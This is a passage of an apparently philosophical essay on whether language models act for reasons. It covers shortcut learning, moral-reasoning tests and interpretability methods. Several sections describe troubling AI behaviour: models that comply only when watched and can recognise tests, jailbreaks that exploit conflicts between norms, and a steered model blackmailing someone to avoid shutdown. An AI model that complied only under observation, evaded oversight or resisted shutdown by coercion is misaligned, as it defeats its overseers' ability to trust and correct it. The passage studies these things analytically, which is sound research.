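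If the objection is that models lack an ability, experiments can help test it. They could check whether a model that has accepted a claim also accepts what follows from it, and gives the claim up when it loses its support, even when this is inconvenient for the task at hand. A model that starts every conversation afresh cannot be held to what it said in an earlier one unless the surrounding software keeps a record. Whether the model would treat that record as a set of commitments or merely as more text is a separate question.

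If the objection is that models lack standing, no such experiment could answer it. People would have to treat models differently, and the law might have to change too. This makes the objection hard to refute, but it also limits what follows from it. We can use it to decide who should answer for a leaked diagnosis, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the assistant will leak one.

On Brandom's account, the two grounds are not entirely independent. His chess player must recognise the other players as judges of chess, so a participant has to be able to hold others to their commitments as well as be held to its own. No law could make a thermometer a participant, because a thermometer cannot ask anyone for a reason. Ability therefore seems to be necessary, which counts against the view that it is irrelevant. Marchettoni's opponents can reply that ability is not sufficient, and that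 a system nobody can sanction is merely behaving in line with the rules.

How much this matters for acting on reasons depends on whether Brandom is right that only participants in the game of giving and asking for reasons have concepts. If he is, an assistant without standing in that game cannot represent that an employee spoke in confidence, so it can neither respond to that reason nor take it as one. But the theory has the same consequence for animals, and the rats that stopped pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike seemed to represent the food without being answerable to anybody. Someone who accepts that evidence can allow that a network might represent a confidence and refuse because of it, even if only people can be called to account for refusing.

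## When training data cannot separate a reason from a cue

A network might represent that an employee spoke in confidence and refuse a request for that reason. Whether it learns to do this depends partly on its training examples, which may fit a cue exactly as well as they fit the reason.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose the developers of the office assistant collect 1,000 requests for information about employees. In 500 of them, the information is confidential and contains medical words, and the assistant should refuse. In the other 500, the information is not confidential and contains no medical words, and the assistant should answer. A system that refuses when the information is confidential and a system that refuses when it contains medical words would both score 100%.

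A very simple learner shows what training can do with such data. Let c be 1 if the information is confidential and 0 if not, let m be 1 or 0 in the same way for medical words, and let the model compute

score = a × c + b × m

The target is 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "answer". The 500 harmless requests score 0 whatever the weights are, so they have no effect on the weights during training. The other 500 require only that a + b = 1. Weights of 1 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.5 each, because the two features always occur together and every correction therefore changes both weights by the same amount.

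This model gets all 1,000 requests right. But a request about an employee's job application, which she mentioned in confidence, scores 0.5, and so does a request about a diagnosis she has made public. Because the scores are equal, no cut-off would make the model refuse the first request and answer the second.

The data allow any split, so the even one comes from how training was set up. Earlier training on medical words alone would leave most of the weight on them, as in Kamin's blocking experiments. The split is also uneven if the input for medical words is twice as strong, so that m is 2 when they are present. Each correction then changes b twice as much as a. The weights end at 0.2 for confidentiality and 0.4 for medical words, so medical words contribute 0.8 of the score.

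If we add some confidential requests without medical words, again with "refuse" as the correct response, a must be 1 on its own, so b must be 0 to fit all the examples exactly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and many of the original examples between new ones, each new example moves a about 5% of the remaining distance to 1. After ten new examples a is about 0.70, and after fifty it is about 0.96. A small number of examples that separate the reason from the cue can therefore correct a model that has seen hundreds that don't.

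A more flexible network could still learn a different rule. The rule "refuse if the information is confidential or medical" also fits the enlarged data, although a weighted sum cannot express it exactly. To exclude it, the developers would need examples of public diagnoses that the assistant should discuss. If all the confidential information in the data also came through one channel, they would need to vary the channel too. An example rules out a rival rule only if that rule gives the wrong answer for the example, and nobody can list every rival rule.

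### Classifiers and agents that learned the cue

Researchers call this shortcut learning. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier, of a kind that predates deep learning, that recognised horses well in a standard collection of photographs. They computed how much each part of a picture contributed to the classification. For many horses, the decisive part was the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text naming their source. The classifier no longer reported a horse when they removed the text, and it reported one in a picture of a car when they pasted the text there. The standard test had not revealed this because its pictures came from the same collection.

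Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen found something similar that year in neural networks trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, when every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, the first usually implied the second (2,158 examples fitted this pattern and 261 contradicted it). McCoy and colleagues wrote new pairs that break the pattern. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, then one of the best language models, scored about 84% on the usual test. On most kinds of pattern-breaking pair, BERT and three other models were right less than 10% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. Adding similar pairs to the training data removed most of the errors.

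A follow-up by McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen shows how little the training data determined what the model learned. They trained BERT on this task 100 times with the same examples, varying only their order and the random starting weights of the last layer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

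In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests with keys, which were scarce during training. When there were more keys than chests, the agent went on collecting keys it could not use. Both behaviours were consistent with the training data. When the experimenters moved the coin in some of the training levels, the agent missed it less often.

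Networks trained on broader data make these mistakes less often. Lifu Tu and colleagues found in 2020 that more general training on text helped models with McCoy's misleading pairs, mainly by helping them generalise from the few counterexamples already in the data. Developers can also now state a rule in words. If they tell the assistant to withhold anything an employee has confided, medical or not, and it understands the instruction, it doesn't need fifty extra examples. But it learns how to use instructions from training, which may have left it sensitive to features that nobody thought to vary.

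### Tests that vary the facts

Moral questions are a good place to look for such features, because people broadly agree that some facts are morally relevant and others aren't. The team from Google DeepMind and several universities that described the facsimile problem has proposed a way to look for them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the team's distinction between performance and competence to Chomsky, who distinguished how speakers use their language on a given occasion from what they know about it.

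Haas and colleagues want tests in which experimenters can change individual facts, some morally relevant and some not. In examples from UAB, one co-author's university, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and it is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A competent system should change its verdict when the party is added but not when the day changes. Experimenters need to test both kinds of fact, since a system that never changed its verdict would pass the test with the day, and one that changed it at every new detail would pass the test with the party.

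The cases also have to be new, because models have read the standard dilemmas together with the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues suggest a case of artificial insemination that makes a father his own child's half-brother, which happens if the sperm donor is the father's father. This looks like incest, but no two relatives have had a child together. A system that raised the usual objections to incest would be responding to the resemblance. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes this approach as adversarial and disconfirming, meaning that the tester looks for cases in which imitation and competence would produce different answers.

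Some experiments have already varied irrelevant features. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four models from 2023 and 2024, varying, among other features, whether a question asked about doing something or about not doing it. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. Models tended to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. On dilemmas from an internet forum, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two ways of asking. For the models, the difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

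The models also favoured inaction. They chose the altruistic option about half the time when it meant changing course, but more than 99% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time either way. This preference is weaker evidence of a cue than the bias towards "no", because many moral philosophers think the difference between doing and allowing sometimes matters. The bias towards "no" has no such defence, since the two answers recommend opposite things.

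Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes how Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of one model, Llama 3.1. Neither the version trained only on prediction nor a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments showed the biases, but the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both. A likely explanation is that the people who scored chatbot responses preferred cautious ones, and that the word "no" often appeared in cautious responses.

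Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to replacing the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld, because the experiments had not controlled for how the options were presented. This flaw undermines favourable results as well as unfavourable ones.

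In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find the relevant facts for themselves. They gave six models and some members of the public twelve published scenarios, which mostly contained only what mattered. Almost 600 other people then judged the answers in pairs. For identifying the morally important features, these judges preferred GPT-4o's answers to the public's about 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 53%. The researchers then used twelve unpublished scenarios, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details included. On these, the judges preferred Claude's answers only about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did worse than the public, while the other three models did about as well as the public.

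The drop fits the idea that models had relied on authors to select the relevant facts, but the new scenarios were also unfamiliar and did not use words like "steal". Isolating the effect of irrelevant details would require testing the same scenarios with and without them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports a more direct test by Shaw and colleagues (2026), in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. A confidence is no less binding because the person asking has had a sad day, so an assistant with this weakness would respond to confidentiality less reliably than tests with neutral wording suggest.

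### Grading the reasoning

Another approach is to grade the reasoning that models write before they answer. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as that it should identify a particular consideration. Across 14 models, the reasoning met about 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% for identifying what was relevant and 48% for weighing considerations against one another. Scores did not rise with ability in mathematics or programming.

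Zhu and Lazar think these results underestimate the models, because a short analysis of a dilemma leaves things out, whereas the experts tried to list everything that mattered. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to list criteria instead, Claude Opus 4.6's lists captured 89% of the experts' content, while its ordinary analyses had scored 71%. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were less general than *MoReBench* required, and that rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

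This is good evidence that models can identify the considerations that usually matter in a kind of dilemma, but much weaker evidence that they respond to the particular facts. A very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, captured 81% of the experts' content in the same way, although its own analyses scored only 54%. A system could list "confidentiality" whenever a story mentions an illness and be right nearly every time. Neither *MoReBench* nor the reply to it replaces a relevant fact to check whether the verdict changes.

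Models may also imitate the language of mature moral reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral justifications of 13 models by stages of moral development and found that nearly all of them used the language of the highest stages, regardless of the model's size. In some models, the justifications did not match the choices. The paper calls this moral ventriloquism and suggests that fine-tuning caused it, though it acknowledges that its evidence is correlational. If small and large models sound equally mature, we can learn little from their language about how well they will choose.

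Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, however, points out that models decide which requests to answer and which to deflect for millions of users, and mostly decide well. No laboratory test covers so many situations. Success on this scale makes it unlikely that a crude cue such as medical vocabulary explains most refusals. It doesn't rule out the influences that Cheung and colleagues found, because a model that leans towards "no" can still be right about the great majority of requests.

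### When norms conflict

Norms that usually favor the same response can sometimes conflict. Raphaël Millière argued in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that such conflicts explain why people can still manipulate models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. An attacker words a harmful request so that refusing it seems to violate one of the other norms. On Millière's view, fine-tuning strengthens separate dispositions without giving the model a robust ability to detect conflicts between them and work out which should prevail. He called this shallow alignment and held that it persisted in the reasoning models available at the time.

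Suppose the employer tells the office assistant that keeping the diagnosis from him is dishonest, and that a really helpful assistant would care about his planning. Neither remark releases the assistant from its duty to keep the diagnosis confidential. If it now discloses the diagnosis, it has let words associated with honesty and helpfulness outweigh that duty without being given a reason to set it aside. If he says instead that the employee has collapsed and a paramedic needs her medical history, he has mentioned a fact that bears on whether to tell him. An assistant that discloses the diagnosis in the second case but not in the first is doing what Millière thinks models cannot do reliably.

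Millière recognises that people fall for manipulation too, but he argues that deliberation makes them more resistant to it. Successful attacks therefore show that a model is sensitive to reasons only in a limited range of cases, not that it never weighs them. They also show that someone who looks for the limits of that range can find them. More capable models may have a wider range, but if Millière is right, conflicts between norms will remain among the cases where they fail.

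### What scores cannot separate

In all these cases, researchers could in principle correct the mistake by adding the right examples. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that no added examples could distinguish always complying with a norm from complying only when somebody might notice a violation. In their example, an email agent trained never to disclose private messages might obey while people review its traffic, then disclose some messages to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops.

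The argument is short. Training adjusts a system according to scores, and scores depend only on conduct that someone or something has scored. If two systems behave in exactly the same way whenever their conduct is scored, every such measure gives them the same result:

L(always comply) = L(comply when scored)

Here L stands for any measure computed from scored conduct. The two systems may differ only in conduct that is not scored. Baum and colleagues add two assumptions that make this a practical problem: systems in use will sometimes act without being scored, and a system can tell these occasions from scored ones better than chance. There is evidence that some current models can often recognise tests, and that some behave differently when they do.

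Baum and colleagues contrast this with goal misgeneralisation, where experimenters can move the coin to a new place and reward the agent for reaching it. Experimenters cannot do the same for unscored conduct, because rewarding it would mean scoring it. Disguising a test as an unobserved situation does not solve the problem, they argue, because the disguised test is scored as well. The system might learn to comply there too and still behave differently in the situations that remain unscored. Developers who repeatedly train against the violations they detect also risk selecting for violations that are harder to detect.

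They extend the argument to rules stated in words. Developers may give a model a document containing a rule to respect confidences. A model that accepts the document's authority will follow it, but so will a model that has learned that following such documents tends to earn high scores. The two would behave differently only where following the document doesn't earn a high score. So a model can have a rule in view without being governed by it, much as Sellars's Smith could state a rule of inference without inferring anything.

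They also argue, less convincingly, that a trained system can record how strongly a consideration counts but not which considerations override others. That is true of a single layer of weights like the one above, but a network with a middle layer can make the effect of one feature depend on another, so that a confidence has no effect once the employee has released the assistant from it. Finding out whether a particular network has learned to do this takes experiments.

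### Built-in preferences and internal evidence

If the scores leave two rules tied, something else about the learner must decide between them. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a mathematical result about what this could be. It concerns an idealised learner that spreads its confidence over all possible settings of a network's weights and updates it as examples arrive. For large numbers of examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

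cost = n × error + λ × ln n

Here n is the number of examples, the error is the average per example, and λ measures how complex the solution is. Training favors the solution for which the formula gives a lower value, so if two solutions have the same error, it favors the simpler one.

The learner can prefer the simpler solution even when it is less accurate. Suppose the simpler solution's average error is 0.01 higher, but its λ is 5 lower. With 100 examples, it loses 1 point for its extra error and gains about 23 for its simplicity, so the learner prefers it. With 10,000 examples, it loses 100 and gains about 46, so the learner prefers the more accurate solution. Real training does not work exactly this way, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say the theory has been a useful guide to it.

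A preference for simplicity could therefore favour the cue, because a model can detect medical vocabulary from individual words, but not whether something was said in confidence. The same preference would count against complying only when observed, because that rule adds a condition to the simpler rule of always complying. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also note a possible preference in the other direction, since a model that can already recognise when it is observed may easily use that ability. They do not say which preference is stronger. Their argument therefore shows that scores cannot establish unconditional compliance, but not that training fails to produce it.

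They also write that the parameters governing unscored conduct receive no training signal. This understates how much training can do. A network usually uses the same weights in many situations, so training that makes an assistant more discreet in scored conversations will tend to change its behaviour in unscored ones too. The scores do not determine what that change will be, but we can investigate it, as McCoy and colleagues did when they compared 100 versions of BERT on sentences outside the usual test.

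Kant's shopkeeper and Kripke's quaddition raise a similar problem about people, but we don't usually conclude that honesty is unknowable. We have long experience of how people who seem honest behave when no one is watching, and we know that they are built much like us. We have less of both kinds of evidence about a new model, so we have less reason to assume that it will keep behaving as it has so far.

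A system's mistakes about when it is being observed can also reveal the rule it follows. Suppose it violates a norm whenever it believes that nobody is scoring it, and it wrongly believes this in 5% of scored tests. In 100 independent tests that give it an opportunity, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. To escape notice, the system would have to be nearly always right about whether it was being scored, or violate the norm only when almost certain that it was not. Further training against the violations that testers found might teach it to do either, so the tests would be more informative if developers kept some of them out of training.

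Baum and colleagues doubt that looking inside the network can settle whether a model really complies or complies only when observed. If researchers learn to recognise internal signs of compliance from cases in which they watched a model comply, those signs may not distinguish the two. If developers then train the model to produce those signs, it may learn to produce them without complying. Researchers can practise on models deliberately trained to misbehave when unobserved, but a model that learned to do this in ordinary training may work differently.

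These are reasons to deny that internal evidence could provide certainty and to keep it out of the training scores, but such evidence would still be useful. If researchers found that a representation of being watched affected whether the email agent disclosed messages, they would have evidence against unconditional compliance that the scores had not provided. If they searched carefully and found that only a representation of the message's confidentiality affected disclosure, they would have some evidence that the agent complied unconditionally.

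## Whether a network represents a reason or only carries information about it

To find out whether a representation of confidentiality makes an assistant refuse, researchers need to know what makes an internal state represent confidentiality. The state must do more than correlate with it. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the tree does not use its rings to keep track of its age. Similarly, a large network will have many internal states that vary with confidentiality, and most of them may play no part in its refusals.

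### How learning can turn information into a reason

The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed an influential answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010) explains that he started from Davidson's view that reasons are causes. But a meaningful thing can have effects that don't depend on its meaning. A soprano who sings a word at the right pitch can shatter a glass, whatever the word means. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's worry that a belief's being a belief might matter no more to what we do than a brick's being made in Hoboken matters to whether it breaks a window.

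Dretske's solution depends on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) illustrates it with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than doing something else.

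Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state of its brain, C, occurs only when the light is on. In Dretske's terms, C *indicates* that the light is on. Indication cannot be mistaken, because a state that sometimes occurred without the light would not indicate that the light is on.

At first, C has no effect on whether the lever is pressed. But presses bring food in the light and nothing in the dark, so learning strengthens the connection from C to pressing. Learning would not have strengthened this connection if C had occurred just as often in the dark. C therefore comes to cause pressing because of what it indicates.

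C's function is now to indicate the light, much as a fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel is left. Anything with a function can fail to perform it. If a reflection later sets off C in the dark, C misrepresents the light as being on. Dretske counts such a state as a simple belief.

When the light next comes on, it triggers C, and C triggers a press. C makes the rat press rather than groom itself because C indicated the light when pressing in the light brought food. What C is about has therefore become a structuring cause of the rat's behaviour, whereas the meaning of the soprano's word had no such role in what happened to the glass.

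On Dretske's account, conditioning can itself create reasons, but inborn reflexes, such as a moth's dive away from the sound of a bat, are not done for reasons. Natural selection explains why moths have that reflex, but what a particular moth's internal states indicated during its own life does not explain why they make it dive. If he is right, the fact that training produced a response is part of the case for saying that the system had a reason.

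Training can recruit a network's internal states in a similar way. Suppose a unit inside the office assistant is active for 90% of the requests the assistant should refuse and 10% of those it should answer, and that the output is currently 0.5 for every request. Under the delta rule, each request for which the unit is active raises its weight by 0.5r if the target is 1 (refuse) and lowers it by 0.5r if the target is 0 (answer). Over ten requests of each kind, the weight gains 9 × 0.5r − 1 × 0.5r = 4r. A unit that was active for half of each kind would gain nothing. The first unit gains control over refusals because it carries information about which requests should be refused.

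Dretske's rat already has an indicator that learning can recruit, whereas a deep network often has to form one. Language models probably both form indicators and recruit existing ones. For example, distinguishing secrets from announcements helps a model predict what people in a story will say next, and fine-tuning can then connect that distinction to refusing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had.

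### Objections to Dretske

Two networks could have exactly the same weights even if one was trained and the other was produced by an astronomically unlikely run of random numbers. They would behave identically, but on Dretske's account only the trained one would have beliefs. Critics conclude that the present wiring explains the behaviour, and that what a state indicated in the past explains only how the wiring arose. Dretske can reply that he wanted to explain how the wiring arose. The objection also matters less for real systems, because when developers copy a trained network, its training explains the copy's weights too.

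*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that Dretske conflates two meanings of "cause", which Dutch distinguishes as *oorzaak* (a cause) and *reden* (a reason). Even if C controls the lever because it indicates the light, it does not follow that the rat regards the light as a reason to press. Dretske offers an account of responding to a reason, but a defender of the taking account will say that he has left out taking it as a reason.

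His account of networks may also leave out desire. To press, the rat must want food as well as represent the light, and Dretske explains desires through what an animal finds rewarding. The system that scored the assistant's answers during training is not part of the assistant used in the office. Anyone who wants to credit the assistant with reasons of Dretske's kind has to find a state in it that plays the role of the rat's hunger, or argue that it doesn't need one.

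The most serious difficulty for the assistant is that learning may not determine what a state represents. In the 1,000 training requests described earlier, medical words and confidential information always occurred together, so a state that responded to medical words indicated both during training. We could say that the state's function is to indicate confidential information, and that it misrepresents a diagnosis the employee has made public as confidential. Or we could say that it correctly represents medical words and the assistant has learned the wrong rule. Philosophers have long had a similar dispute over whether a frog that snaps at dark spots represents flies or merely spots.

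Both descriptions predict that the assistant will refuse to discuss the public diagnosis, so the useful question for predicting its behavior is what the state varies with when the reason or the cue occurs without the other.

### Theories of content applied to networks

Dretske's theory is a form of teleosemantics, which holds that a state's function determines what it represents. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière extended this approach to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The problem is how the lists of numbers inside a model could be about the world and not only about other numbers and words. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state carry information about something in the world, which it can do indirectly because what people write varies with what they are writing about. They also require that a selection process have favoured the state because it carries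 that information. They argue that fine-tuning on people's preferences can meet the second requirement, because people prefer true answers and truth depends on the world. They think prediction alone might meet it too, but only in limited domains.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend externalism, the view that what a system's states are about depends partly on facts outside it. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the calculations, but she finds nothing in them about credit. With different training examples, the same program could have learned to assess people's political affiliation. On their view, the score is about credit risk because of the network's causal history, which includes training on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. They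 argue that existing externalist theories fit people too closely, and that philosophers need to make them more abstract before applying them to machines.

Lucie also wants to know which considerations led to her score, whether it was her income, her late payments or her interest in French film. The bank tells her that no single point in the network means anything in particular and only the network as a whole assesses her. If the bank were right, SmartCredit would produce a meaningful verdict without having any reasons for it. To attribute reasons to a network, we need to find content in the states that lead to its answer as well as in the answer.

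Salay, in *An Unconventional Look at AI*, denies that current learning systems represent anything in their own right. She argues that a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs only encounters pixels. We can see that its activity corresponds to the difference between cats and dogs, but for the network itself there are no cats or dogs. Human eyes also receive only light, so the argument needs another difference between people and networks. Salay's answer is that perceiving is something a whole organism does by interacting with objects over time. She infers that a learning system is less likely to track a category the more that category depends on extended situations, as words and social norms do.

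Language models have since done much better with words and norms than one would expect from this. Her point about interaction is also weaker for confidences than for cats, because people create a confidence largely by saying certain things and don't perceive it as they perceive a cat. When the employee confides in the assistant, she says those things to the assistant itself.

Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that training compresses text in a way that preserves its statistical patterns but not the connections between particular claims and the evidence for them. A model can therefore reproduce the form of a well-supported claim without the support. This is a good reason to be cautious about facts that a model recalls from training. The argument is weaker when the evidence is the employee's own message, which the assistant processes again each time it answers in that conversation.

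### Reading a state and changing it

None of these theories specifies which states a particular network contains. To find out, researchers examine its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They might record the hidden state h at the end of 1,000 conversations, half of which contain a confidence, and find the weights w and the constant b that best predict which half each came from:

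P(confided) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds the results, and σ turns the sum into a probability, as it did for the reward model. The researchers should then test the probe on confided job applications and public diagnoses, in case it has learned to detect medical words. If it passes, the hidden state contains information about whether someone spoke in confidence. But the assistant might not use that information, just as a person's voice carries information about her age that she doesn't use to find out how old she is.

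To learn what the network uses, researchers have to intervene. They can represent "told in confidence" as a direction d, which is a list of numbers as long as h, scaled to length 1. *Steering* adds some amount α of this direction, and *ablation* removes whatever amount is already there:

steering: h becomes h + αd

ablation: h becomes h − (d · h)d

If the employer asks about a diagnosis that the whole office knows, and steering with the direction makes the assistant refuse, then the direction can influence refusals. If the diagnosis is confidential, and ablating the direction makes the assistant reveal it, then the assistant had been relying on the direction to refuse.

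A third method, *patching*, copies part of the network's activity from one conversation into another that differs in one respect. Suppose the assistant's preference for refusing is 3 when the employee has confided that she is applying for another job, and −2 when she has announced it. If researchers copy one component's activity from the first conversation into the second and the preference rises from −2 to 1, that component alone can produce 3 of the 5 points of difference.

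Interventions can also give misleading results. A large enough change to a network's activations in almost any direction will disrupt it, much as a thought made Davidson's climber lose his grip by unnerving him. Researchers should therefore compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions, and check that the assistant still answers unrelated questions normally. If removing a state has no effect, the network may still normally use that state, because another part may compensate when it is missing.

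Whether a network uses a state also depends on the task. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two internal features that both seemed to be about green. (A feature is a recurring pattern that a separately trained tool extracts from a network's activity.) Inhibiting one feature changed the answer to "red", and inhibiting the other had no effect. But when the researchers asked for the numerical code that programmers use for green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

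They found a similar split in a test where an assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and that it could prevent this by blackmailing him. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to. The researchers strengthened several features related to desperation, and only one made the model blackmail him. That feature connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. An office assistant could likewise have one feature that helps it draft a confidentiality agreement and another that affects whether it keeps a confidence, and a probe might find either one.

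### Experiments on moral concepts

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked what the components behind a model's moral verdicts respond to. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong", the components that produce that answer might respond to moral content, to anything that calls for a judgement of conduct, or only to the word "morally".

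Researchers tested 14 versions of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, all small by current standards, with between 1 and 14 billion weights. They used patching to pick out ten attention heads in each model, components that bring in information from earlier tokens, that affected moral answers. They then wrote new pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, some in prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence, and some in ways that involved no judgement of conduct. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs passed.

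The "moral" heads had about as large a share of the total effect on pairs about other norms as on moral pairs. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the others was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Without "morally" in the prompt, their share was just as large when something good or bad merely happened to a person. The heads therefore seem to belong to a general system for evaluation. The models did depend on them, since removing their output reduced the preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from an existing set of moral examples, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable cases by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

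Features that had seemed to be about morality in earlier tests did worse, because they mostly detected the words "morally" and "ethically". They would be poor evidence that a model represents what makes an action wrong.

The models represented which kind of norm was at stake. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was a matter of, each model favoured the raters' answer for between 81 and 92% of the prompts. But interfering with the direction for the moral standard weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models they tested this way, so those seven hardly used their information about the kind of norm in reaching a verdict.

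This does not show that the models failed to respond to reasons. The fact that makes a theft wrong differs from the fact that makes a remark rude, but a system could represent both and then evaluate them with the same mechanism. Moral psychologists disagree about whether people do this. For the assistant, whether the mechanism receives the fact that the employee spoke in confidence would matter much more than whether it handles only confidences.

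Other experiments show that a morally relevant representation can affect an answer without representing a reason for it. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) steered eight models with directions that represent a "moral history", a record of earlier good or bad deeds. In seven of them, steering moved choices in the intended direction, both towards a good history and towards a bad one. In seven of the eight, steering towards a good history also had a larger effect than describing the good deeds in the prompt, by up to 13.9 percentage points, though not all the differences were statistically significant. An earlier good deed does not usually make the next one right, so when a good history led these models to choose well, it did not justify their choices.

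*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found directions in a Qwen model that correspond to framing a moral question in terms of rules or consequences. Steering along one of them raised accuracy from 61.3% to 65.0%. The largest gain, from 18.3% to 31.7%, came on examples framed by consequences that called for a permissive answer. Steering moved the model's answers about as much as rewriting the question did, which fits the paper's view that the directions capture how someone framed the question. The wording of the employer's request may likewise sway an assistant, though it has no bearing on whether the employee spoke in confidence.

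The results of removing directions from a model are hard to interpret without proper controls. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) removed directions for different moral categories from the model OLMo-2 7B, and each removal most damaged the model's performance on text in the same category. The paper calls this result preliminary because it did not compare the effects with those of removing random directions.

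### Turning internal activity into text

Probes and steering directions require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A newer kind of tool describes a hidden state in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. The pair scores higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

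This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and a fluent description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods. Even an accurate description, like a probe, may pick up something in a hidden state that the network goes on to ignore. If the tool produced "she told me this in confidence" just before a refusal, researchers would have a good hypothesis to test by ablation.

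Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why tools that inspect internal activity had become more urgent by December 2026. His team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. One motive is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only what a model writes may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. According to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article on the update, methods that inspect internal activity can already help to find problems that such monitors might miss, but Anthropic does not yet consider these methods reliable enough to be the main defence.

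### Representing that something counts against an action

Suppose that careful ablation shows that a representation of "she told me this in confidence" drives the assistant's refusals. It could still work as a mere trigger, like the state that makes Quinn's man turn on radios. The experiments described so far have trouble with this distinction, because in ordinary cases the confidence, its counting against disclosure and the refusal all occur together. Experimenters would need cases that separate them:

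| Situation | Told in confidence? | Does anything count against telling? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer asks about a diagnosis she has confided | Yes | Yes | Withhold |
| She has since released the assistant from the confidence | Yes | No | Tell |
| She has collapsed, and a paramedic asks | Yes | Yes, but her safety outweighs it | Tell the paramedic |
| She has announced the diagnosis to everyone | No | No | Tell |
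| She never confided it, but the person asking wants to harass her | No | Yes | Withhold |

A state that represents that the information was shared in confidence should be active in the first three situations. A state that only triggers refusal should be active in the first and last. A state that represents something as counting against disclosure should be active in the first and last, and also in the emergency, where the assistant is right to disclose the information.

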